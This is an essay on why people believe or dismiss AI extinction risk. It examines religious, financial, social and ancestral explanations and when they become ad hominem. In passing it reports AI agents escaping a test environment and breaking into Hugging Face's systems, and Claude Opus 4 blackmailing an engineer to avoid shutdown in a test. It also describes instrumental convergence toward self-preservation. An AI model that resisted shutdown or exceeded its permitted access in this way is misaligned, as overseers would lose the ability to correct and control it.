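# Psychological and Sociological Explanations of Beliefs about AI Risk, and What They Show

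## The dispute over AI risk and the difference between causes and reasons

In this dispute, AI risk means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Specialists disagree sharply about how likely that is. Many people on both sides also have a theory of why their opponents think as they do, such as that they grew up expecting the end of the world, belong to a tight social circle, or have money at stake. Such a theory is an origin explanation, which is an account of what caused someone to hold a belief, as distinct from the reasons the person would give for it. Whether such explanations reveal anything about AI, or only something about people, is an old kind of philosophical question that has lately become practical, because legislators and voters have to decide which specialists to believe.

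### The two positions

People who worry about AI risk think it is substantial, and their main argument starts from AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Nate Soares describes a feedback loop that humans can only watch without understanding, and in which they perhaps then become obstacles. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that now campaigns for a halt to AI development. The worried add that nobody would need to build in hostility, because staying switched on is useful to an agent with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence.

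The unworried think the risk is negligible. They see AI systems as tools that have no drives of their own and that people can correct or turn off, and they expect progress to be slow enough for ordinary safety engineering to keep up. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, made part of this case in Seoul in October 2026. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24, he said that present systems are not clever enough to control people, that AI advances gradually across many fields, and that developing it under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

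The dispute depends mainly on whether AI systems acquire goals as they become more capable. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI and found that their opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate things, and that current language models have broad abilities but no motives. Someone who accepts this can agree with nearly everything the worried say about how capable future systems will be and still not share their worry.

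The estimates span nearly the whole range of probabilities. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who put it below 1% in 2023. In odds, the two figures differ by a factor of at least 9,800. LeCun has not softened his position since then, as the headline of Forlini (2026) shows: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

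Other specialists fall in between. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, has given odds of 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). In a much larger survey that Field cites, roughly 40% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

These people were not all answering the same question. Some estimated the probability of extinction and others that of a more loosely defined catastrophe, and only some set a deadline. Agreeing on definitions would probably narrow the range a little, but it would not reconcile 99% with zero, so at least one of two people who know the field well is badly wrong. This is a large part of why explaining these beliefs by their origins is appealing. If both men have the technical knowledge, it's natural to suspect that something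 else explains their disagreement.

### The Coxon episode

The question of who believes in AI risk, and why, reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities from enormous amounts of data. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and "gambling with our lives".

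IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that the most widely repeated line was that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Read literally, this is a claim about what Coxon's colleagues think, and two of them supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and added that current models do not pose this threat but that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed the account. The public therefore soon had good evidence that some well-placed people inside the laboratories are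 sincerely worried about this risk.

Coxon's argument for the claim itself was much simpler. He said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow* that a sufficiently advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", but maintained that today's systems are safe to use.

More than 100 million people saw the posts within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026. Since the argument had hardly changed, Lichtenberg looks to the audience to explain the difference. Public opinion had turned against data centres, which made people more receptive to the warning. There may also have been what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep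 running into it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so we can't infer from the size of the audience whether Coxon was right.

Critics quickly turned from Coxon's warning to Coxon himself. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), on the conservative American site Townhall, highlighted a $20,000 scholarship he received in 2022 from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a funder of AI-safety advocacy. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relayed a Pirate Wires report that a communications firm had helped arrange his interviews, although he had told Fox News that he had worked with no third parties. Both articles concede that none of this refutes what he said about AI.

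In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement of people worried about AI before he joined either company, though Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. Others accused Coxon of being a plant. His answer gave Althouse (2026) her title, *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*. If the answer is honest, it shows that Coxon is sincere, but not that his beliefs are true.

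### Three questions about one belief

People arguing over Coxon treated three questions as one: what caused him to believe in the danger, whether his reasons for believing in it are good, and whether the danger is real. An everyday case shows how much the answers can differ.

A hypochondriac wakes with a headache and concludes that he has a brain tumour. His anxious temperament causes this belief, and he has drawn the same conclusion from every headache for years. His reasons are poor, because nearly all headaches come from something else, but he does have a brain tumour. His brother, who worries about nothing, has found a lump on his neck and assumes it is harmless. That belief also comes from temperament and is just as poorly reasoned, but it may well be true. A doctor who wants to know whether either man is ill will order a scan, because even an accurate history of their personalities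 would not show whether they are.

The cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. A scan can cause a radiologist to believe that a patient has a tumour and also justify that belief. A person can also start with a bad motive and find good reasons later. A woman who took up astronomy mainly to annoy her father may still have calculated an orbit correctly. Being able to explain how a belief arose does not discredit it, because true beliefs have causes too.

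If Goertzel has the history right, his account of Coxon therefore answers the question about causes, but it makes the feedback-loop argument no stronger or weaker. The same is true of explanations for why some people are unconcerned. A critic might attribute LeCun's calm to his having founded an AI company, AMI Labs, but would still have to address LeCun's argument that progress is gradual.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about the judge

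A fact is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how much more likely. A shadow on a scan is strong evidence of a tumour, but a headache is very weak evidence because people without tumours have headaches too. Even a fact that fits a claim perfectly is not evidence for it if it fits the opposite claim equally well.

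Some of the evidence in the dispute concerns the world. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an event is more likely if advanced systems tend to pursue ends that nobody set them than if they are simply tools, so it is some evidence for the worried side, though how much is open to argument. An unworried reader can reply that badly secured software has always done damage, and Coxon, who regards the break-in as a warning shot, agrees that present models are not intelligent enough to cause extinction.

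Other evidence concerns the judge, the person whose opinion one might rely on. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told the news site Axios he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions a common suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Because Coxon gave up his shares, he is unlikely to be warning of the danger for that reason. But giving them up has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

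A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the person had never spoken. The Hugging Face break-in would matter just as much if Coxon had stayed in his job and kept quiet. The vesting date matters only because it affects how much weight a listener should give to the opinion he voiced. Philosophers call an assertion testimony when it is used as evidence for what it asserts. Testimony is good evidence to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if it were false, so it is reasonable to ask about the speaker's knowledge, honesty and financial interests.

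These are fair questions to ask about particular claims, however, and Coxon made several such claims. He says he spent four months at Anthropic, but Townhall says it was less than two. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains of lies on this subject. If the lower figure were right, Coxon would be a less reliable witness to what people at Anthropic say in private, and his honesty would be in doubt. The argument for expecting self-improving AI to escape control, which he did not invent, would be unaffected. Marcus, who has long criticised the industry's claims and rejects extinction by 2030 outright, makes roughly the right distinction. He says Coxon can testify to what people in the laboratories think, but that some of what Coxon says is outside his expertise.

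### Why most people have to judge the judges

It would be better to ignore the judges altogether and weigh the evidence about the world, but hardly anyone can. A newcomer would need years of study to form an independent view on whether goals emerge in advanced systems or how fast a system could improve itself. Even a career in AI may not be enough, given that 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

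So people rely on someone else's judgement, often openly. When Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, he appealed to what "the very people building this technology" admit. This is an argument from testimony, with the unstated premise that those who build a thing are best placed to know its dangers. A writer in Prospect objects that the press accepted this premise with almost no inquiry into where the claims came from. The same article quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks news coverage presents people in the industry as the experts and everyone else as sceptics.

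Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, goes much further. He holds that assessing the warning realistically requires understanding the people who make it, and he then gives a long history of the internet subculture many of them come from. A reader who cannot check the arguments can fairly ask for some information about the people making them. But it is hard to separate the facts that bear on how reliable those people are from those that are merely strange or unflattering, and a history of a subculture will contain plenty of both.

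Credentials, the usual shortcut, don't help much here. Journalists call both Hinton and LeCun a "godfather" of AI, yet Hinton puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% while LeCun has no concerns at all. A reader who decides to trust the most eminent computer scientist still has to choose between them, and will probably look for some other difference, such as who pays them or who they associate with.

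## What each side says about why the other believes what it does

Writers on both sides explain their opponents' beliefs by much the same factors: religion, fear, social circles, the history of their ideas, and money. Some also answer their opponents' arguments, while others only explain how someone could come to hold such a view, which leaves the arguments unanswered.

### Worry as a substitute for religion

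Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the circles they now criticise, argues in detail that beliefs about AI can replace religious faith. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres says that the ideology behind the race to build advanced AI promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". Torres likens the singularity, the hypothesised moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture, and visions of AI catastrophe to the last judgement. They also liken cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, to resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain affiliated with Harvard, also sees religious parallels, and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski drew some in a 2016 talk.

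Resemblances like these are easy to find. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a day of fire and a remnant of survivors, but few people would call them religious for that reason.

Torres's own history is better evidence. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith and took up transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology. Torres has said it filled "a religion-shaped hole". So the substitution has happened in at least one case, but there the new faith replaced worry rather than causing it. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls discovering the futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2006 and being mortified by his estimate that a civilisation at our stage has a "better than even chance" of surviving. Torres's first thought was that perhaps nobody should develop these technologies. Reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity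 Is Near* gradually persuaded Torres that nothing could stop them, and Torres came to welcome the singularity and later worked as a research assistant on the book's sequel.

The religious explanation fits Kurzweil better than it fits most pessimists. Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* reports that he eventually said yes when an interviewer asked whether AI was his religion. He expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The religious language applied to people worried about AI often comes from others. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, likens Hinton to a "modern-day prophet", which describes his public role but doesn't explain his beliefs. In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), the religion scholar Liz Bucar says that everyone has an eschatology, a picture of where the world is heading, and counts political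 optimism as one. If she is right, having an eschatology does not set the worried apart from anybody else.

Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, suggests why such a belief might be attractive. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he writes that some believers find it reassuring to think about the end of the world, because they see it as a sign of God's power and believe they are on God's side. He sees something similar in people who develop AI and also predict that it could kill everyone. Both prophecies include a possible escape, since God may spare the faithful and engineers may save humanity by aligning AI with human values. This explanation might fit people who fear AI and build it anyway, but it fits someone like Soares, who wants them to stop, much less well.

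Neither Epstein nor Johnson discusses whether people could control a superintelligence. Torres thinks that any attempt to bring about the techno-utopia will end in human extinction, which is a surprising view for a critic of people who worry about AI risk. Torres therefore rejects the creed but agrees that the race to build superintelligence could kill everyone.

An essay in The Blaze (2026), a conservative American outlet, combines the religious explanation with a religious rebuttal. The writer calls the worry "The Evil God Delusion" and says that people who worry about AI have cut God out of their worldview, leaving humanity defenceless against a malevolent machine. They also argue that no evil god exists or can exist, even if people try to build one. This rebuttal at least engages with the conclusion, though only for readers who share the theology. It also misses the argument from instrumental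 convergence, which doesn't require the machine to be malicious. The writer mentions that AI might kill us by accident, but treats this as another version of the evil god.

Another explanation, similar to the religious one, is fear of death. The idea is that someone who badly wants to escape death will see a technology that might abolish it or might kill everyone as the most important thing in the world. Torres points to the promise of immortality. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, defending Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder of Soares's institute) against the charge of favouring extinction, calls him one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have ever met. But a person who hopes that AI will cure ageing has a strong motive to want it soon and to think it safe. And since nearly everyone fears death, that fear alone can't explain why only some people worry about AI. Valentine Smith,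 another writer from the rationalist community, proposes trauma as the explanation instead.

### TESCREAL, an argument from ancestry

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also offer a historical explanation. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements, and Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The letters stand for:

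- transhumanism;
- extropianism, a 1990s community that discussed mind uploading and settling other planets;
- singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity would be good and that people should help it along;
- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology;
- rationalism, which formed around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong;
- effective altruism, which brings a similar style of reasoning to charity;
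- longtermism, which makes influencing the far future a moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task) are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They cite Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They conclude that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

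Only that last step concerns worry. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper with the questions of how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to try to build it. Globaia, in notes to its summary, adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds all the views in question. The history may therefore explain much about the movement but very little about why a particular engineer worries.

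Torres has good evidence that the ideas passed from person to person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders and some of its early funders had ties to effective altruism. Torres also cites a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which describes him talking excitedly to a friend about Kurzweil's book in 2007 and says that both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shaped his outlook.

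It's much harder to show a fault in an idea by tracing its ancestry. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also did the early work on statistical regression, and nobody rejects regression because of that. An idea's origin counts against it only if something objectionable has survived from that origin and the argument still depends on it. Something objectionable might well have survived in a person's values. Their vision of a good future could depend on ranking some groups of people above others, and knowing where the vision came from is a reason to check whether it does. The feedback-loop argument, however, has no premise about the worth of any group.

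Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, complains that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many parts of AI's history that don't fit. Torres replies that whether it is polemical depends on the reader, and that the danger is a good reason to be upset. This reply doesn't address the complaint about history. Tracing the pursuit of AI to these movements is persuasive only if the author has also looked at people who pursued it without any connection to them, and plenty of researchers wanted to build thinking machines before most of these movements had names.

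In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. They told Religion News Service that their main objection is that it groups people who disagree about the very thing in dispute. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who worry about AI expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Torres sees this as a disagreement within one movement, and even adds effective accelerationism, which favours rapid and unregulated AI development, to the bundle. Torres thinks the accelerationists and the effective altruists disagree about timing but want the same eventual multigalactic civilisation. Brennan partly agrees, comparing the dispute to Lutherans' particular hatred of other kinds of Lutheran.

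Both could be right, because they are explaining different things. Shared intellectual origins may help explain why so many people in Silicon Valley think superintelligence is possible and important. But they can't explain why some of these people fear it and others are eager for it, since Torres says both camps have the same origins.

Besides tracing the ancestry of the ideas they criticize, Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument. They urge researchers to give up on building a supposedly all-knowing system and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on Huxley's place in that ancestry.

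### The "cult" of Anthropic

Other critics attribute people's beliefs to the group they belong to now. Their usual example is Anthropic, because so many of its staff openly worry about the technology they build.

Journalists were using religious language about Anthropic well before it went public. In February 2026, Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* reported that people close to the company described a "cult-like atmosphere". Twice a month, chief executive Dario Amodei gathers his staff for a "Dario Vision Quest", a long talk on safe AI, geopolitics and the future of work. Boris Cherny, one of the lead engineers, said that anyone there would say they joined to make AI safe. The same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that Amodei spends this time on company culture.

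Comparisons to religion returned on a larger scale in November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest flotation in history. Omni's *Amodeis "sekt"*, a Swedish explainer, says Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post investigation of the company found a culture close to that of a sect. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, Tiku wrote that employees genuinely think they know what is best for the world. A former employee told her that many employees think it is responsible for the firm to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* treats the share prospectus as a creed. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, writes of brilliant young people whose presumption has led them to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places".

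In *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, published by NDTV, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson says former Anthropic employees told her that the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict when talking to other staff. She attributes this to groupthink, in which people choose agreement over criticism. If she is right, agreement among a hundred Anthropic employees is much weaker evidence for that view than agreement among a hundred people who reached it separately.

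The worry probably didn't come from groupthink, because the founders left OpenAI already thinking it too relaxed about safety, and a company with that reputation will attract applicants who feel the same way. The culture may make unconcerned recruits worried, or it may only gather worried people and keep them worried. To find out, someone would have to compare what employees believed when they joined with what they believed a year later, which a columnist can't do by talking to people who have left. People in the wider social circle certainly disagree with one another. Brennan describes going to Bay Area parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct.

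People who call Anthropic a cult also disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, calls the company's worldview insular and dysfunctional and thinks its warnings are science fiction. D'Ancona fears that Anthropic's headlong progress is bringing an AI apocalypse closer. Olson objects to the company's reasoning that it must work rapidly on self-improving AI to stay ahead of the "least cautious actors". This is an argument against what Anthropic does, and someone who thought extinction very likely could make it too. The Nation comes closer to disputing the risk itself. It argues that language models reproduce the outputs of human intelligence without having any, and if that were true, the feedback loop of AI improving itself could hardly start.

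Critics sometimes call AI safety advocates a cult without giving an argument. In April 2026, on the day someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, Andreessen posted that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack.

### Who profits from alarm

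Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna suspect that much of the alarm is advertising. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), which Religion News Service quotes, they acknowledge that some people who sign public statements about extinction are genuinely concerned. For others, they say, the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and bring in money. They say Altman and Elon Musk are seeking investment in their companies, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is seeking funds for a research centre.

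Adam Becker argues more broadly in The Atlantic that the technologists who invoke an AI apocalypse are usually "grifters", and that even the sincere ones serve the same interests as the people who promise utopia, because both make the technology sound all-powerful. A Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's Alexa+ is some evidence that companies see it this way. In it, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant murdering him in various ways, and Amazon evidently expected this to sell the product.

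Bender and Hanna's claim is about motives, whereas Becker's point about sincere believers is about the effects of their belief. The effects of a belief don't explain why anyone holds it. Umbrella sellers may be glad that a man predicts rain without having influenced his prediction. To turn Becker's point into an explanation, one would have to add some kind of selection effect. For example, investors might give more money to founders who talk about godlike machines, so that those are the founders we hear from. That is plausible, but it explains who gets an audience rather than why they believe what they say.

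Wilcox argues that Anthropic gains financially from frightening predictions because they help it win government restrictions that would hurt its competitors, especially those who offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He points out that Amodei has lobbied for limits on chip exports and that the company has hired former government officials. Much of this is on the public record, and it shows that Anthropic could gain from alarm. But Wilcox undermines his own case by citing an extreme simulated shutdown test in which the model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. He says a company with this record can't lecture others on responsible AI. He may be right, but a worried reader would cite the same test as evidence that AI systems may resist being switched off.

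The simplest version of the hype explanation is that company insiders don't believe what they say. For Anthropic, there is evidence against this from before the company was rich. Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited in 2023, when it had about 150 employees and a cramped office with no security. In NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), he reads from the notes he made after his first visit. He wrote that there was nothing "fake or cynical" about the staff's anxiety, that he had never covered a more worried company, and that he couldn't see why anyone would invest in it. These are one reporter's impressions, but he recorded them privately, at a time when alarming people about Claude did not look like a good way to get rich. His notes also don't suggest that the staff took comfort from the idea of the world ending.

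Employees' incentives are very different now. By d'Ancona's figures, the average employee's wealth reached $59 million when trading began. Employees have pledged to give away half of their shares, which would still leave about $30 million each. Money made in 2026 can't have caused a belief that someone already held in 2023, but it could well stop them from changing their mind. It also gives new recruits a motive that the early staff largely lacked.

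The hype explanation is weakest for people who want AI development to stop, because asking governments to shut down an industry is an unlikely way to promote it. Bender and Hanna say that nearly everyone worried about AI regards its development as a net good, but the institute that Bourgon works for campaigns for a halt. An organisation can still raise money by frightening donors.

Bender and Hanna recommend ignoring both utopian and apocalyptic visions and attending to the effects AI already has on jobs, information and the environment. This is advice about priorities, and a person could follow it while thinking extinction quite likely. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender and Gebru wrote with two colleagues, does make an argument about the systems themselves, that language models string words together without any reference to what they mean. In *The Future Doesn't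 Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz tells readers of an alarming forecast to ask who stands to benefit, whether a peculiar social setting has blinded the forecaster, and what data the number rests on, though only the question about data could show that the forecast has no basis.

### Why the unworried are calm

Explanations of unconcern are older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly but that it influences most of those who think about the subject. He explained that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest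 of creation, and would most like this to be proven, because then humans could not lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking most.

Turing didn't think this objection substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He did answer the others with arguments. To the theological objection, that God gives souls only to humans, he replied that this would place a strange limit on an omnipotent being. In addition to this reply, he connected the objection's popularity with the wish to feel superior. But Turing was discussing whether machines could think, and many people who are unworried about AI now accept that they can, or soon will, and see no danger in it. His explanation doesn't apply to these people unless it is extended to say what they are afraid to admit.

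The best-known explanation of belief by financial interest comes from the novelist Upton Sinclair. He recalled telling audiences during his failed 1934 campaign for governor of California that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. The remark suits any industry under criticism, and people worried about AI can easily apply it to researchers at AI companies who see no danger in their work. But it is not an argument about AI, and it doesn't fit everyone those companies employ, since Hubinger is paid by Anthropic and is openly worried.

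Yoshua Bengio, who changed sides, offers a more personal explanation. He shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for the research that modern AI is built on. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies ever saying this, but he describes a psychological struggle and hopes it can help explain why rational colleagues who share his values disagree with him so strongly.

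In the same essay, Bengio says he did not think for most of his career about how others might misuse his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted", and adds that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control to superhuman AI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shook him, and TIME reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. He compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

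Bengio's account is valuable because few scientists describe their own resistance in public, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. He describes inattention more than denial. He didn't pay attention partly because he judged that the systems of the time were nowhere near human level, which was sensible in 2005. In these passages, he feels distress once he holds the new belief, so they show that the conclusion hurt him, not that fear of being hurt had kept him from it. People who have changed their minds may also remember having been more blind than they were.

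Bengio's example also shows that people can overcome attachment to their life's work. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry, and then works through the arguments. He is one of the few people who explain the other side's beliefs, apply the explanation to themselves, and still address the arguments. LeCun, who has had a similar career, may simply find the arguments bad, so Bengio's example doesn't show that LeCun is suppressing a similar fear.

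Torres has also offered a religious explanation on this side. Torres (2017) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Christian and Muslim doctrine rule out human extinction. Every person has an immortal soul, and humanity ends up divided between heaven and hell, so people will always exist somewhere. Torres argued that believers would therefore worry less about anything that threatens to wipe us out, and cited a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn, which found that Christians overwhelmingly do not expect humans to become extinct, and research on attitudes to climate change. None of that evidence concerned AI. Apart from mentioning the Doomsday Clock and some expert estimates, the article doesn't really argue that the doctrines are false or that the dangers are real.

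The Blaze's essay on the evil god, published nine years later, is close to an example of what Torres had in mind. It quotes a monk who says he would go mad at the state of the world if he did not know that God will have the last word.

### The same mechanism for opposite beliefs

Almost every explanation people give for why some worry about AI risk has a counterpart for why others don't.

| Mechanism | Used to explain worry | Used to explain unconcern or enthusiasm |
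|---|---|---|
| Religion | Torres and Epstein: AI takes the place of a faith | Torres: God will not let humanity die out |
| Money | Bender and Hanna: alarm attracts investment. Wilcox: alarm brings rules that hurt competitors | Sinclair: a salary depends on not understanding |
| Fear | Torres: the hope of escaping death raises the stakes | Turing: the truth would be too dreadful |
| Group | Olson: staff find the house view hard to contradict | Epstein: the rival camps resemble denominations, each sure of itself |
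| Pride in one's work | Olson: the company sees itself as averting doomsday | Bengio: it hurts to think that one's own work is dangerous |
| Ancestry | Gebru and Torres: talk of safety belongs to a movement rooted in eugenics | Torres: accelerationists belong to the same bundle |

Religion and money are the clearest cases of explanations that critics can use against either side. Suppose a researcher owns shares in an AI company. If she warns of extinction, a critic can use Bender and Hanna's explanation, that she is advertising. If she says there is nothing to fear, the critic can use Sinclair's. Since the critic can cite the shares to explain either statement, they don't explain why she made one and not the other. If shareholders are about equally common among the worried and the unworried, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and learning that someone owns shares barely helps predict what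 she thinks. Whether they are equally common is a question for research on funding.

The same goes for religion. In a single article, Torres says that faith can make people indifferent to catastrophe and that a breakthrough such as superintelligence could stir up enthusiasm for the end times, as had already happened among some Christians who identified AI with the Antichrist. Both effects may be real, but then we can't predict whether a religious person will be worried or calm without knowing what that person believes. Knowing that someone has lost their religion doesn't help either, since Torres lost theirs and became an enthusiast for a time.

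More specific explanations are easier to test. For example, researchers could check whether people who believe that God has promised to preserve humanity worry less about AI than other believers do. The two explanations based on money make opposite predictions. If Sinclair's effect is stronger, people who depend on AI for their living should be calmer than equally knowledgeable people who don't. If Bender and Hanna's is stronger, they should at least sound more alarmed. The examples of one company and one person are too few to settle the question, but they are weak evidence against each explanation. Anthropic's staff are rich and worried, which counts against Sinclair's, and LeCun founded an AI company and dismisses the risk of extinction, which counts against Bender and Hanna's.

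To explain a belief fairly by a motive, a critic could write down which belief the motive should produce before finding out what the person thinks, but hardly anyone does this. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, describes a "fear-greed complex" that he says paralysed him when he worked at the company and that he now finds everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. This may describe the mood accurately, but fear and greed together could explain why someone warns about AI risk, plays it down, or does one in private and the other in public.

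## When an explanation of a belief is an ad hominem

An ad hominem argument responds to a claim by citing something about the person who made it. An explanation of why someone fears AI, such as a nervous temperament, becomes an ad hominem when a critic offers it as a reply to what that person said about AI. The reply can still be fair, depending on what the critic concludes from it.

### The abusive and circumstantial forms and their relatives

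Suppose a researcher called Maria argues that an AI able to improve itself would probably escape human control. Her critics could go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse:

- An abusive ad hominem attacks her character or intelligence: "Maria is a hysteric, so we can ignore her argument."
- A circumstantial ad hominem points to her situation, usually to something she stands to gain: "Maria's salary comes from a charity that campaigns against AI, so her argument is worthless."
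- Poisoning the well discredits her in advance: "Before Maria speaks, remember that her movement trains people to make doom sound reasonable."
- The genetic fallacy infers that a belief is false, or true, merely from how it arose: "The idea of machines turning on their makers comes from science fiction, so it's false."
- Bulverism assumes that she is wrong and explains how she came to be wrong: "Why do clever people like Maria fall for this? Because they are afraid of dying."

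The genetic fallacy needn't mention Maria, since an idea has the same history whoever holds it. It can also be used in an idea's favour, as when someone says that a belief must be right because it is ancient. A critic who commits the genetic fallacy by bringing up science fiction infers from that origin that the idea is false, whereas a Bulverist assumes that the idea is obviously false and only tries to explain why Maria believes it.

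Poisoning the well is the hardest to answer, because it discredits in advance whatever Maria says next. Her opponent can treat even a calm, good argument as proof of how well she was trained. The name goes back to John Henry Newman. In 1864 he complained that Charles Kingsley had accused the Catholic clergy of not valuing truth, and had so made readers suspicious of anything Newman might say in his own defence.

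The philosopher Douglas Walton, whose book *Ad Hominem Arguments* appeared in 1998, divided the circumstantial form further. He used "circumstantial" only for the charge that someone's circumstances contradict what they say, and treated the charge that they have something to gain as a separate type, bias. One of his standard examples is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly call this hypocrisy, but it doesn't weaken the medical evidence against smoking. Critics make the same charge against Anthropic's staff when they ask how anyone who thought AI might kill everyone could go to work building it. That is a good question about the staff's sincerity, but hypocrites can still be right about the risk.

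Walton thought many ad hominem arguments were reasonable but weak. They can give an audience reason to trust a speaker less until the speaker answers them. They are fallacious when a critic treats them as a refutation or brings up the speaker's character when it is irrelevant to the question.

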